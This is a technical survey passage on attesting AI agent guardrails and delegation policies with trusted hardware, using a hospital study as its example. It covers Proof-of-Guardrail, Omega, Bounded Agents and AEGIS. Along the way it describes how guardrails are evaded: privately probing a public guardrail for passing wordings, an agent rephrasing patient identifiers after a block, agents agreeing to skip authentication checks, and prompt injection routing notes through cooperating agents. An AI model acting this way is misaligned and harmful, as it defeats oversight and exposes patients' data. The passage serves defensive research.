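The agents in the experiment used GPT-5.1, and that model and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services. The evidence therefore covers the code that sent each message for screening and acted on the verdict, but not the model that produced the verdict. If the service running Llama Guard 3 replaced it with a cheaper model, *m* and *d* would still pass the user's checks. At a minimum, the hospital should confirm that *f* fixes the service's address and that the firm doesn't run the service itself.

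Grigor and colleagues suggest notarising transcripts of the encrypted connection to such a service. The agent's operator can then prove what the service returned without revealing the account's secret key, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. A notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. However, Grigor and colleagues assume that the service behaves as specified. Another proposal, *AEX* (2026), has the service sign a statement linking each request to its output. Like the transcripts, this statement doesn't prove which weights produced the output.

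Attested inference would provide that proof, but the guardrail model would have to run inside a TEE. Llama Guard 3 is as large as the model Schnabl and colleagues ran in a Nitro enclave. At the speeds they measured, checking every tool call this way would probably be too slow for a chat service.

### When the guardrail runs and fails

In the ToxicChat test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe cases. The other 46 percent would pass through the guardrail and receive valid evidence.

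A dishonest developer can do better than wait for such mistakes. Since the guardrail is public, they can run a private copy and test as many wordings as they like, with nobody watching. If each wording of a harmful response had an independent 46 percent chance of getting through, five attempts would produce at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.54^5 \approx 0.95$$

Real attempts aren't independent, but a developer can also learn from each failure and then write the successful wording into *A*'s private prompt. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows more generally that calibrating a guardrail on benign data isn't enough once an attacker can alter how inputs are represented. ToxicChat consists of ordinary users' conversations, so even 54 percent may be too optimistic when a developer is trying to evade the check.

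The figure is also a poor guide for an agent that acts. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites evidence that a model's refusals in text don't reliably indicate whether its tool calls are safe. An agent may also try something else when it is blocked. For example, if the guardrail stops an e-mail containing a patient's name, the agent might send the patient's initials and date of birth instead. Ray shows that a guardrail's scores on a fixed set of examples need not predict how it performs once its refusals change what the agent does next.

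Keeping the guardrail secret from users wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still have a copy. It would also make the evidence less useful, since outside reviewers couldn't read the code behind the measurement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible way to review private code, in which a language model inside a TEE audits it and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. A third party could in principle supply a guardrail hidden from the developer too, but the developer could still probe it by sending inputs and seeing which ones it blocks.

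The developer might also bypass the guardrail. Jin's account of the prototype assumes that the agent can't run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, which is a strong assumption because people often use agents to run commands. A program in the enclave requests evidence for whatever text it receives. If *A* could run its own code, it might send that program a response that *g* had never screened, and the user would receive genuine evidence for it. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting *A* to prompts and other text that the computer can't execute. A developer whose agent needs custom code would then have to publish that code as part of *f*. Even then, *f* must have no exploitable bugs, and Jin describes the software as a research prototype.

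### Which guardrails deserve approval

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as "proof-of-safety". A badge showing that a guardrail has been attested could make a dishonest agent more convincing. For example, the finance assistant could recommend its developer's shares in words that the fact-checker fails to flag, and the badge might lead users to trust the advice more.

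Jin's employer, Sahara AI, develops infrastructure for agents and makes a stronger claim for the method. Its *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* says the proof eliminates the easiest and most common failures, in which a developer skips the guardrail, swaps it for a weaker one or advertises one that doesn't exist. This is largely right for a user who checks the evidence properly and knows which guardrail to expect. But a developer could still publish a guardrail that approves every message, and the evidence that it ran as published would be valid.

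Proof-of-Guardrail's remedy is for a wider community to agree on which guardrails count as good practice, so that users can accept only measurements on an approved list. Sahara AI argues that open guardrails also let researchers find and fix weaknesses faster. Both points are reasonable, but the list would be as hard to maintain as the lists of approved software in the TPM designs. A widely approved guardrail also helps attackers, because a wording that defeats it may work on every agent that uses it.

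Approval is most informative when a reviewer can tell from the code what the guardrail will do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three sets of agent tests and found that symbolic guardrails, which apply explicit rules instead of asking a model, could enforce 74 percent of them. That figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what such rules can enforce. It might also differ for real hospital policies, because a language model wrote the policy for the medical tests.

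A rule could restrict the research firm's agent to e-mailing addresses on the hospital's list. The guardrail compares each address with the list before the agent can send anything, so if the code is correct and the agent has no other way to send mail, proof that the check ran is also good evidence that it worked. A rule that allows three reads per record needs a guardrail that can count the reads of each record. Ray proves that a rule-based gate can enforce a safety policy only if its memory can distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones.

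A rule against revealing a patient's identity is much harder to enforce, because an unusual diagnosis and a small town may identify someone without a name. The hospital could have the guardrail block all free text and allow only approved fields, such as an age band and a diagnosis code, but the firm would lose many harmless summaries. Some policies make such losses unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers undecidable policies, meaning those for which no program can correctly classify every possible output. If a model can produce any output, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

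## Omega, an attested platform for cooperating agents

Suppose the research firm now splits the work between two agents. A coordinator fetches the doctors' notes from a database and passes them to an analyst, which extracts the diagnoses. The hospital wants to limit which tools each agent may use and whom it may contact, and wants evidence that software outside the agents enforces those limits.

Omega, a research system published in December 2025, runs many agents inside one confidential VM with a confidential GPU, and checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEE-based protection for agents, counts Omega among the more complete systems of its kind.

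### One VM with three privilege levels

Giving each agent its own confidential VM isolates it from the others, but this is slow and uses a lot of memory. In tests by Omega's developers, an agent started 181 times faster in Omega than in its own confidential VM, and a group of agents used less than a tenth of the memory.

SEV-SNP protects a VM from its host, but by default it doesn't isolate the programs inside the VM from each other. Omega therefore uses an optional SEV-SNP feature that divides a VM into privilege levels, where software at a lower-numbered level can restrict what higher-numbered levels access.

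| Level | Software | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Sets the memory permissions of the other levels and contains a virtual TPM |
| 1 | Agent platform, with an orchestrator on top | Creates sandboxes, handles the network and disk, launches agents and enforces policies |
| 2 | Agents and the language model, each in its own sandbox | Do the work, with no direct access to the network or disk |

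The privilege levels stop an agent from altering the policy engine, which is part of the orchestrator. All agents run at level 2, so the platform separates them from one another by giving each its own address space, as an ordinary operating system does. The processor stores the permissions for each level in the ownership table that the Fabricked and RMPocalypse attacks corrupted, so a similar attack might also remove the barrier between the agents and the policy engine.

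Omega's virtual TPM is in a monitor inside the VM, where the hypervisor cannot access it. The processor measures this monitor before the VM starts. As the VM boots, Omega measures the firmware and the platform and compares the measurements with reference values stored in the monitor. If either measurement is wrong, the boot stops, whereas an ordinary TPM would record the wrong value and let the machine continue.

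### Launching agents and checking their calls

The firm's application would start as follows.

1. The firm packages its agents, a policy and a supervisor program, and puts the package in a registry. It can add LoRA weights, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task.
2. When the first request arrives, the orchestrator fetches the package, validates it and starts the supervisor in a sandbox.
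3. The supervisor chooses a model for each agent, sets which tools and other agents it may contact, and has the orchestrator launch it.
4. The coordinator receives the request and starts work.

Agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and outside services, and message each other through a similar standard called A2A. In Omega, both kinds of message go to the orchestrator first. Its policy engine extracts the destination, function and arguments, and forwards the message only if the policy permits it. Otherwise the agent receives an error and can try something else.

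The engine checks the agent's tool calls and messages, not the plan behind them. Omega's developers reason that the language model may produce a bad plan, but that the harm comes from the tool calls and messages that carry it out. A malicious instruction hidden in a doctor's note could therefore take over the coordinator's planning, but the engine would still stop the coordinator from sending the notes to an address outside the policy.

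### Writing a policy

The developers' example is a financial application, in which a coordinator fetches market data and gives it to an analyst. The coordinator's policy has two rules, shown here with slightly simplified syntax:

```
allow_tools :- functionIs("market_data")
allow_a2a   :- endpointIs(analyst_id)
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The coordinator may call a tool if the function is `market_data`, and may send a message if the recipient is the analyst. Omega blocks any tool that no rule permits. The analyst in this example only queries the language model and returns its answer, so it needs no tools.

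Rules can also restrict a function's arguments, for example to approved files or e-mail addresses, or require the user's permission before a call. Another rule limits the number of calls. In one of the attack tests, a malicious instruction tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The core of the rule against this is:

```
p :- functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)
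```

Here `le` means "less than or equal to", so the agent can buy one guitar and gets an error if it tries to buy another.

Changing the 1 to a 3 would not enforce the hospital's limit of three reads per record. `numCalls` counts all calls to a function, regardless of the record, so the agent would have to stop after three reads in total. Either the database tool would have to count the reads of each record, or Omega's language would need a new predicate. The count would also need rollback protection, which it could get from Omega's encrypted log, whose entries carry values from a trusted counter. The hospital would have to confirm that the count is kept in that log.

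A small mistake can stop a rule from working. Omega's compiler checks that a rule is correctly formed, but it would still accept one in which the developer misspelled the function's name inside `numCalls`. The rule would then count calls to a function that doesn't exist, so the count would stay at zero and the rule would never block a purchase. The attestation evidence would correctly show that the faulty rule was in force.

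Developers write policies as templates, and users supply the values with each request. The hospital could fill in the list of permitted e-mail addresses without learning the policy language. But someone it trusts would still have to read the firm's template, because the list has no effect if the template never refers to it.

### Separate limits for each agent

Omega allows a launched agent's policy to be wider than its launcher's. The developer sets each agent's tools and contacts separately, and the policy engine checks each call without comparing one agent's permissions with another's. Only the supervisor can launch agents, so an agent can delegate work only to agents that the developer has already set up.

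This makes the set of agents easier to review, but two agents with sensible limits can still do something together that neither could do alone. Suppose the firm adds a third agent, a reporter, that e-mails the study's staff. The coordinator may read notes but has no e-mail tool, and the reporter may send e-mail but can't open the database. If the coordinator follows an instruction hidden in a note and sends the full note to the reporter, which then e-mails it to the staff, the policy permits each step.

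A rule on the reporter's e-mails could prevent this, for example by allowing only numbers and diagnosis codes in the message body. But the hospital would notice the need for such a rule only by considering all the agents' policies together. Messages can travel in six directions among three agents, and in 90 among ten. If the reporter had inherited the coordinator's ban on e-mail while working on the coordinator's request, it would have had to refuse.

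### Differential attestation

Measuring a large model again for every question would waste time, so Omega measures most components once and reuses the results. Its developers call this differential attestation.

On first use, the hospital sends a nonce to the platform, which generates a fresh key pair. The processor signs evidence covering the monitor's measurement, the nonce, the public key and a hash of the GPU's evidence. The hospital also receives the virtual TPM's measurements of the rest of the platform. If everything matches, the hospital uses the public key to agree on an encryption key with the platform. This should defeat the simple relay described earlier.

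The hospital next sends its request, its policy and another nonce. If the application has not run before, Omega measures the agents' code, their policy, the model and any additional data, and stores the results. After the agents finish, it measures only what is new and returns a report that can be summarised as

$$D = \big(M_{\text{stored}},\; H(x),\; H(p),\; H(r),\; n\big)$$

where *M* stands for the stored measurements, *x* is the input, *p* is the user's policy, *r* is the result and *n* is the nonce.

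| Part measured | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | Once, before the first request |
| Model | 15.6 s | Once, then reused |
| Agent | 1.6 s | Once, then reused |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | Every request |

Fifty requests would need about 36 seconds of attestation in total. Measuring everything again each time would take more than 21 minutes.

The report covers the input as well as the output, whereas the Proof-of-Guardrail demonstration left out the input. The hospital also checks the platform before revealing any notes. If the firm submitted the requests instead and fetched the notes from the hospital's server, the server would have to check which policy was in force before releasing anything, because the report on the result would arrive only after the notes had been sent.

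Because the hospital attests the platform only once, it could keep using a machine after researchers publish a flaw in its firmware. For a 30-day study, repeating the platform check every day would be safer and would add 8.3 seconds.

Omega also logs each agent's launch, its calls and the policy engine's decisions, in a format that reveals later changes to the log. The hospital receives the relevant part of the log with each result. It could see, for instance, that the coordinator tried four times to contact an unknown server, even though the engine refused every attempt. The hospital would then have reason to check that day's notes for a malicious instruction.

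### What the proof assumes

The failures of attested TLS showed that a plausible protocol can easily bind evidence to the wrong thing. Omega's developers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves security properties of protocols or finds attacks on them. The attacker in their model controls the network and can read, change or drop any message. The model also includes compromised participants who have leaked their secrets.

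They proved one property for each phase. The property for the first phase is, in simplified form:

$$\text{AttU}(c, s) \Rightarrow \text{AttG}(c, s) \wedge \neg K(s)$$

If a user accepts key *s* as belonging to an Omega machine with configuration *c*, then a genuine machine with that configuration established *s*, and the attacker doesn't know *s*. The second-phase property is that if a user accepts a report of a result for a request, then a genuine Omega machine computed that result for that request using the required application, model, data and policy, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result.

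The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that the connection to the registry is secure. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that use a stolen attestation key, which the TEE.fail attack can obtain. The developers also analysed the two phases in separate models, so the analysis could miss a mistake in how the phases fit together. The proof covers the protocol but not the policy engine's code, so both properties could hold even if a bug made the engine misread a message.

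### The cost in speed

Omega's developers measured speed on WebArena, a set of 811 tasks on realistic websites, such as tracking an order or replying to a social media post. They left out two of its six sites for technical reasons and used a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They compared the average time per turn, which is one step of the agent's work.

Omega took 7 percent longer than running each agent in an ordinary VM, and 36 percent longer than running each in a container, a lighter form of isolation that relies on a shared operating system. Both alternatives used the GPU without its confidential mode. Omega was 5 to 20 percent faster than running each agent in a separate confidential VM, mainly because its agents start sooner and exchange messages through shared memory instead of a network connection. These figures exclude the time for measurements, so the firm's first request would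 take considerably longer.

A policy check takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 1.7 seconds for a request to the language model. The hospital could require a check on every call without the firm noticing much of a delay.

### The attack tests

*MCPSecBench* (2025) presents a test environment for MCP with 17 attacks on clients, servers, hosts and the protocol itself. Omega's developers kept the framework but wrote their own attacks. They left out several types, such as malicious tool descriptions, that they say Omega's design prevents, so the experiment doesn't test that claim.

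Omega's developers used five scenarios with 20 user prompts each and ran them ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. In each scenario, a malicious instruction in the agent's context tried to trigger a harmful call to a mock tool. The original benchmark used a language model to judge whether an attack had worked. The developers found this unreliable and had the mock tools record whether the attack worked instead.

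| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with a policy | How the policy stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an attacker | 99.5% | 0% | Lists of permitted servers and addresses |
| Repeating a purchase | 90% | 0% | A limit on the number of calls |
| Opening a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | A list of permitted files |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | No rule permits the tool |
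| Changing the amount of a payment | 100% | 0% | The user must confirm |

The second column shows how little the model's own judgement protects the user. The zeros in the third column are less informative, because the developers knew the attack in each scenario when they wrote the policy for it, and an exact rule that forbids a call will always block it. A hospital, by contrast, has to write its policy before it knows how anyone will attack.

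The result in the last row also depends on an attentive user. The user asks the agent to transfer $125, and the malicious instruction adds $1,000 to the amount. Omega then asks the user to confirm the payment. The attack fails only if the user notices that the amount has grown to $1,125, and someone who approves dozens of these requests a day may miss the change.

Blocking the harmful call doesn't always get the agent back to its task. The developers also measured how often each model made the correct tool call.

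| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policies help a little, because some agents change course after receiving an error. But an attacker who can't steal the notes could still spoil much of the study, especially if the firm uses a small model. The table also has no column for a policy without an attack, so it doesn't show how often Omega's rules would interfere with ordinary work.

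### Limits of the prototype

The developers tested a version of Omega without the three privilege levels or the trusted boot. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent to an agent's running time. That estimate is plausible, since a switch takes about a hundredth of a millisecond and an agent needs only a few per turn. But they have not shown that the isolation holds, because their attack tests used malicious text and never had an agent try to break out of its sandbox and reach the policy engine.

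Omega's threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks and assumes that a component with the right measurement behaves as expected. Omega runs on Linux and its orchestrator is written in Python, so a reviewer would have much more code to examine than in a single-purpose enclave.

A serious bug in the platform could expose every agent in the VM. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), designed for phones and similar devices, instead puts the agent, the language model and each outside application in separate confidential VMs. Each component's owner checks its VM before sending it any secrets, and the VMs communicate through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. This design added less than 5.15 percent to the running time compared with ordinary processes. The tests used a development board that imitates the necessary Arm hardware, because that hardware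 wasn't on sale yet. AgenTEE's threat model also excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

Omega's shared VM makes sense for a cloud company that hosts thousands of agents and starts them on demand. The research firm has only a few agents and would run them for a month, so it could give each one its own VM. It would still need a policy engine that every message must pass through, and the hospital would have more machines to attest.

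Encryption also leaves some information visible to the host's operator. Forough and colleagues point out that the operator may learn which tool an agent called, when it delegated a task and how many rounds the work took. If the coordinator queries an HIV clinic's database just after a particular patient's appointment, the operator may be able to guess that the patient is receiving HIV care without reading the notes.

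They also judge that Omega doesn't fully solve freshness or provenance in long chains of delegation. Freshness means that evidence and results are recent, and provenance means a record of where a result came from and which attested components influenced it. Suppose the firm's analyst passes some of the notes to an agent at another company, which then uses a third company's agent. Omega's policy engine can allow or block the first message, but it can't control where the second company sends the notes.

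## Certifying that a subagent runs under inherited constraints

In Omega, the developer decides in advance which agents exist and what each may do. Other agents create subagents while they work, to handle parts of a task that nobody foresaw. The hospital can't review a subagent that doesn't exist yet, so it needs assurance that its limits on the first agent also bind every agent descended from it. Such limits are called inherited constraints.

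Suppose the hospital gives the research firm's coordinator four rules:

- It may read one folder, `/study/notes`.
- It may send data to one domain, `results.hospital.example`.
- It must stop when the hospital withdraws its authority.
- It may create two helpers, and no helper may have wider rights than the agent that created it.

The coordinator creates an extractor to pick out diagnoses. The extractor finds that some notes are in Portuguese, so it creates a translator. The translator now handles patient data, but the hospital does not know the translator exists.

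### What the hospital has to check

Several designs from 2026 cover parts of this problem. The single certificate described below combines them with attestation. This combination is an inference from those designs, not the protocol of any one of them.

The hospital can't leave enforcement to the agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which two agents were required by policy to authenticate each other but agreed to skip the check in one direction. The paper concludes that such rules belong in deterministic software outside the language model. The hospital therefore needs evidence for the runtime, the platform that launches the agents and passes on their tool calls and messages. The attestation exchange is the ordinary one, with the platform in place of the policy monitor.

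The platform has to add a hash of the extractor's policy to what the hardware signs, because evidence about the platform alone doesn't show which rules it applied to the extractor. The hospital also needs the policy in readable form, because hashes can show that two policies differ but not which one permits more. If the extractor's tools are fixed at launch, the evidence can cover them too. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest this as a speculative extension and warn that individually harmless tools may be harmful in combination.

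The extractor's policy must also have a signed link to the coordinator's. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compare ways to sign such links. In the simplest, the child signs a record that contains a hash of its parent's record. Anyone who steals the child's key can then sign a new record that names any parent they like. Liu and Yu's remedy is for parent and child both to sign the link. Adapted to policies, the two might sign

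$$L = \big(H(P_{\text{parent}}),\; H(P_{\text{child}}),\; k_{\text{child}},\; n\big)$$

where *P* is a policy, *k* is the child's public key and *n* is a nonce. If another company runs the translator, a thief with that company's key can't pass off their own agent as part of the hospital's study.

But if the research firm holds both keys, it can sign any link it wants, and Liu and Yu exclude this case from their threat model. The platform would therefore have to generate the keys inside the TEE and keep them there. In Liu and Yu's test on Amazon's cloud, checking a complete chain took 5 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for the hospital to do it at every launch.

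Each helper needs its own new key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, generates a new key pair for every child agent. If the extractor reused the coordinator's key, the hospital couldn't tell their requests apart or withdraw authority from only one. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an agent's software and keys, so enforcing uniqueness requires tying the agent to hardware. Otherwise, two copies of the extractor with the same key would look like one helper. Putting the new public key in the hardware's evidence ties that key to one launch, provided the connection also resists relay attacks.

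Enforcing the limit of two helpers also requires counting them. Liu and Yu note that a signature can't reveal excess children, since each child may have a valid link. They suggest a signed limit and a counter for each parent. But if each parent has a separate counter, the extractor could have two helpers, each of those could have two more, and so on. Three generations would contain 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 helpers.

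*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, avoids the same problem with money by reserving a subagent's spending limit from its parent's remaining budget. The hospital could treat permission to create subagents the same way. The coordinator starts with two launch permits, uses one to launch the extractor, and gives the extractor the other. The extractor uses that permit to launch the translator, and the platform refuses any further launch.

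The remaining requirement is proof that nobody can launch agents outside the platform. Attestation can't provide this, because it only describes what one machine has loaded and can't show that the firm has no others. But the hospital can release the keys to the notes only to agents with a complete chain of links, so that any uncertified agents the firm starts can't read the notes. The platform must also stop its own agents from sending notes to an outside model or tool, because that would amount to recruiting an agent there. In this example, the single-domain rule prevents this.

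AESP is stricter about launches, requiring the person in charge to sign a subagent's certificate and policy before the subagent is created. The hospital would then know about the translator before the translator received any notes, but someone would have to be available to sign whenever an agent needed a new subagent.

### Checking that permissions only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines an agent's scope as four sets: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). When a parent creates a helper, the platform combines the parent's scope with the scope that the helper's role calls for:

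$$R_{\text{helper}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{helper}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

*A* and *D* follow the same rule as *R*. The helper therefore gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes and all the prohibitions that appear in either.

Suppose the extractor's role calls for reading `/study/notes/2025` and `/study/billing`. The coordinator has no access to the billing folder, so the extractor gets only the 2025 notes. Its role doesn't include sending data outside, so neither it nor the translator can. A malicious instruction in a note might take over both, but they could pass data only to each other and the coordinator. The main advantage of narrowing, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), is that even a fully compromised helper stays within the permissions it received.

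*Mandato* (2026) expresses an agent's authority as a signed mandate and treats a request for wider rights as invalid instead of trimming it. That seems better for the hospital, since an extractor that asks for billing records may already have been hijacked, and trimming the request could hide the warning sign. Mandato also prevents a helper from weakening human oversight, so if the hospital requires a person to confirm each transfer, the helper can't switch to automatic approval.

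To verify the translator, the hospital has to check the whole chain of policies. It compares the extractor's policy with its own copy of the coordinator's policy, then the translator's policy with the extractor's. Checking only the last pair would miss an extractor whose policy was already too permissive. The hospital uses its own copy of the coordinator's policy because the firm could otherwise supply a more permissive one.

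To make the comparison, the platform has to work out where a path really leads, both at launch and at each use. `/study/notes-old` begins with the same characters as `/study/notes` but is a different folder, and a shortcut inside the permitted folder may lead to the billing records. Agents from different companies may also describe permissions in different terms. Otsuka and colleagues report that services lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably tell whether one permission is narrower than another. They also found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. The hospital would probably have to define the vocabulary itself and keep all the helpers on one platform.

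| What the hospital checks | For the extractor | For the translator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Evidence for the approved platform, with a new nonce | The same, and separate evidence if it runs on another machine | Ordinary attestation |
| Policy | The hash in the evidence matches the readable policy | The same | Omega measures agents' policies; doing so for helpers created during the work is an inference |
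| Link | Signatures from coordinator and extractor | Signatures from extractor and translator, plus the previous link | Liu and Yu; the policy hashes in the link are an inference |
| Permissions | No wider than the coordinator's | No wider than the extractor's | *InterSAGE*, *Mandato* and Muruaga |
| Session key | New | New | *InterSAGE*; keeping the key in the TEE is an inference |
| Places left for helpers | One | None | Inference from *AESP*'s budgets |
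| Launches elsewhere | No keys to the notes without a complete chain | The same | Inference |

### Bounded Agents: the theorem and the tests

Muruaga's design also gives each chain of agents a budget that limits delegation depth, total exposure, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, activity across domains, and computing cost. These limits can fall but not rise from parent to child, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child's limits.

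For exposure, or "blast radius", the system's operators give each resource *r* a score *b(r)* between 0 and 1, according to how much harm its misuse could do. An agent can reach only the resources in its scope that its remaining budget covers:

$$BR(p_i) = \{\, r \in R(p_i) : b(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{used}}(p_i) \,\}$$

The theorem is that this set never grows from one agent to the next:

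$$BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1})$$

A subagent can't reach anything its parent couldn't, because its resources are a subset of its parent's and its remaining budget is no larger.

The theorem allows exposure to stay the same at every step, so an extractor with the same rights as the coordinator would satisfy it. By default, Muruaga's design cuts the ceiling at each step to 70 percent of its previous value. If the coordinator starts with a ceiling of 1 and nobody has used any of the budget, the extractor gets 0.7 and the translator 0.49. Muruaga scores a customer's personal record at 0.72. If a patient's notes had the same score, the coordinator could read them but the extractor and translator couldn't, so the hospital would have to choose other settings.

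The theorem also compares each agent only with its parent. If the coordinator had created two helpers directly, each could stay within its own limit while together they used more than the coordinator had left. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared count. AESP has one for money, since it also deducts everything a subagent spends from its parent's budget.

Forbidden combinations address a problem that narrowing can't. The platform records the types of action taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, even if different agents take the two actions. A ban on reading confidential data and then sending something outside would have stopped Omega's coordinator from passing the reporter a full note to e-mail. But the hospital's coordinator has to read notes and send results, so the hospital would need to exempt that pair and depend on the rule about the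 permitted domain instead.

Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The software gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This shows that the implementation follows its own rules. More informative tests, covering 609 combinations of a task and an attack, simulated a model under an attacker's full control by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run.

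| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection reduced agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. It also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from zero to 39.9 percent. An attacker can read data in one session and send it in another, because the history covers only one session. Muruaga acknowledges this limit and notes that nobody has checked the proofs by machine.

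The design assumes that the attacker can't compromise the gateway that checks actions, the software that evaluates policies, the audit store or the signing keys. A company can reasonably assume this about its own systems when the threat is hijacked agents. The hospital can't, because the research firm runs all of them and may be the attacker. If the firm ran them inside a TEE, attestation could give the hospital some evidence for the assumption. The theorem would then be only as reliable for the hospital as the TEE's isolation.

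### AEGIS: attesting what agents do

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) presents AEGIS, which attests an agent's actions instead of its code. It is for research clusters that many users share. A monitor in each machine's kernel records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. The monitor signs a summary every second, and a central verifier compares it with the agent's limits. The verifier can have the agent slowed down, cut off from shared storage, suspended or terminated.

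In a controlled test, these limits alone detected three of the four types of attack that Li and colleagues constructed. Adding a search for known malicious instructions caught the fourth. A version that checked only file paths caught none. Four attacks are too few to predict how AEGIS would do against new ones, but the test shows that a limit on folders isn't enough.

AEGIS also compares agents with each other and raises an alert if one writes a file that another soon reads. That could reveal the extractor passing notes to an agent that shouldn't have them. But AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. In tests on real hardware, the median delay was half a second, and by then the attacks had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, enough for a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

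Li and colleagues trust the kernel, the monitor and the cluster's job scheduler, and therefore the people who operate them. If the firm runs the cluster, it can falsify the record of what its agents did. Running the monitor inside an attested VM might prevent this, but AEGIS doesn't do so.

### Rules that fit in a policy and rules that don't

Code can check the hospital's rules about the folder, the domain and the number of helpers by comparing each request with a list or counter. How well these checks protect the data depends on what the hospital put in the list. The domain in the example belongs to the hospital, so a hijacked coordinator that hides patients' names in its results only sends them back to the hospital. If the firm owned the domain, the same rule would allow the firm to take the data out.

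Suppose the hospital adds a fifth rule, that the agents may use the notes only for a study of heart disease. It can hash that sentence, and the evidence can prove that every helper received it, but not that any helper followed it. If the firm tells the extractor to count smokers for an insurance company as well, every permission check still succeeds, because the extractor opens the same folder and sends its results to the coordinator as before.

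Forough and colleagues describe this as a general problem with delegation between agents. The user's intent is expressed only in natural language, which each agent in the chain can misread or change. Attestation can establish which code ran at each step, but not whether the agents preserved the user's original intent.

There are partial remedies. Mandato copies a declared purpose into every log record, which gives an auditor something to compare with the agent's actions. Muruaga translates the purpose into permitted resources and types of action before work begins. This fails when the attack resembles the task. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in his tests, 14 used a type of action that the user's task also required. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose having a separate model compare risky requests with the task description. This model would be isolated from the agent so that the same malicious text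 can't mislead both. They haven't tested the proposal, and the model would make mistakes as other model-based guardrails do.

The certificate also can't reveal a mistake in the hospital's rules, as with the misspelled function name in Omega. Suppose someone types `/study` instead of `/study/notes` in the coordinator's policy. The extractor and the translator can then both inherit access to the billing records. The platform still certifies the wrong rule because their permissions are no wider than the coordinator's, the hashes match and the signatures are valid.

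Similarly, one of Muruaga's benchmarks labeled a tool called DataExfiltrationTool as "write", so the ban on reading data and then sending it outside didn't apply. Inheritance makes such mistakes easier to look for, because the hospital can focus its review on one policy. But if the review misses a mistake, every helper may inherit it.

### Making the agents stop

The firm can block a message that withdraws the coordinator's authority, just as it could block a deletion message to an enclave. When InterSAGE revokes an agent, it also revokes all of the agent's descendants. This helps anyone who later checks the chain against an up-to-date list, but it doesn't stop agents on a platform that never receives the revocation.

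If permissions expire unless the hospital renews them, the hospital can end the agents' authority without sending a stop message. For example, if each permission lasts five minutes and the hospital issues the last one at 10:00, then decides at 10:02 to stop, the coordinator's authority ends at 10:05. InterSAGE requires a child's permission to end no later than its parent's, so the extractor and the translator must stop by then too. The firm can't extend the agents' authority by blocking the hospital's messages.

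| | Stop message | Permission that expires after five minutes | Hospital approves each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm blocks messages | Agents continue | Agents stop within five minutes | Agents stop before the next action |
| The network fails by accident | Agents continue | Honest work stops if the failure lasts | Honest work stops at once |
| Messages from the hospital in 30 days | One | 8,640 | One for every action |

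The firm may still be able to falsify the platform's clock or suspend the VM, as it could with an enclave, but the hospital can use its own clock for anything that passes through its servers. After 10:05, the hospital refuses to send more keys or accept results. The agents may still be able to read notes whose keys the platform already has, which is another reason to release keys a few at a time.

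A five-minute permission would suit a study that can tolerate short interruptions. For an agent that monitors patients, an accidental stop might do more harm than a few extra minutes of unauthorised reading, so the hospital might prefer a longer permission. Expiry also can't undo earlier actions. If the translator has already sent the coordinator a wrong translation, the error may remain in the results.

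### Evidence of a state and the ability to govern

The argument for certifying helpers is that the hospital only has to know what the translator can reach, without predicting what it will do. The checks are fast, since 99 percent of Muruaga's authorisation decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer. The chain of signatures also helps an investigator find out which agent created which, and so which company to question after a leak.

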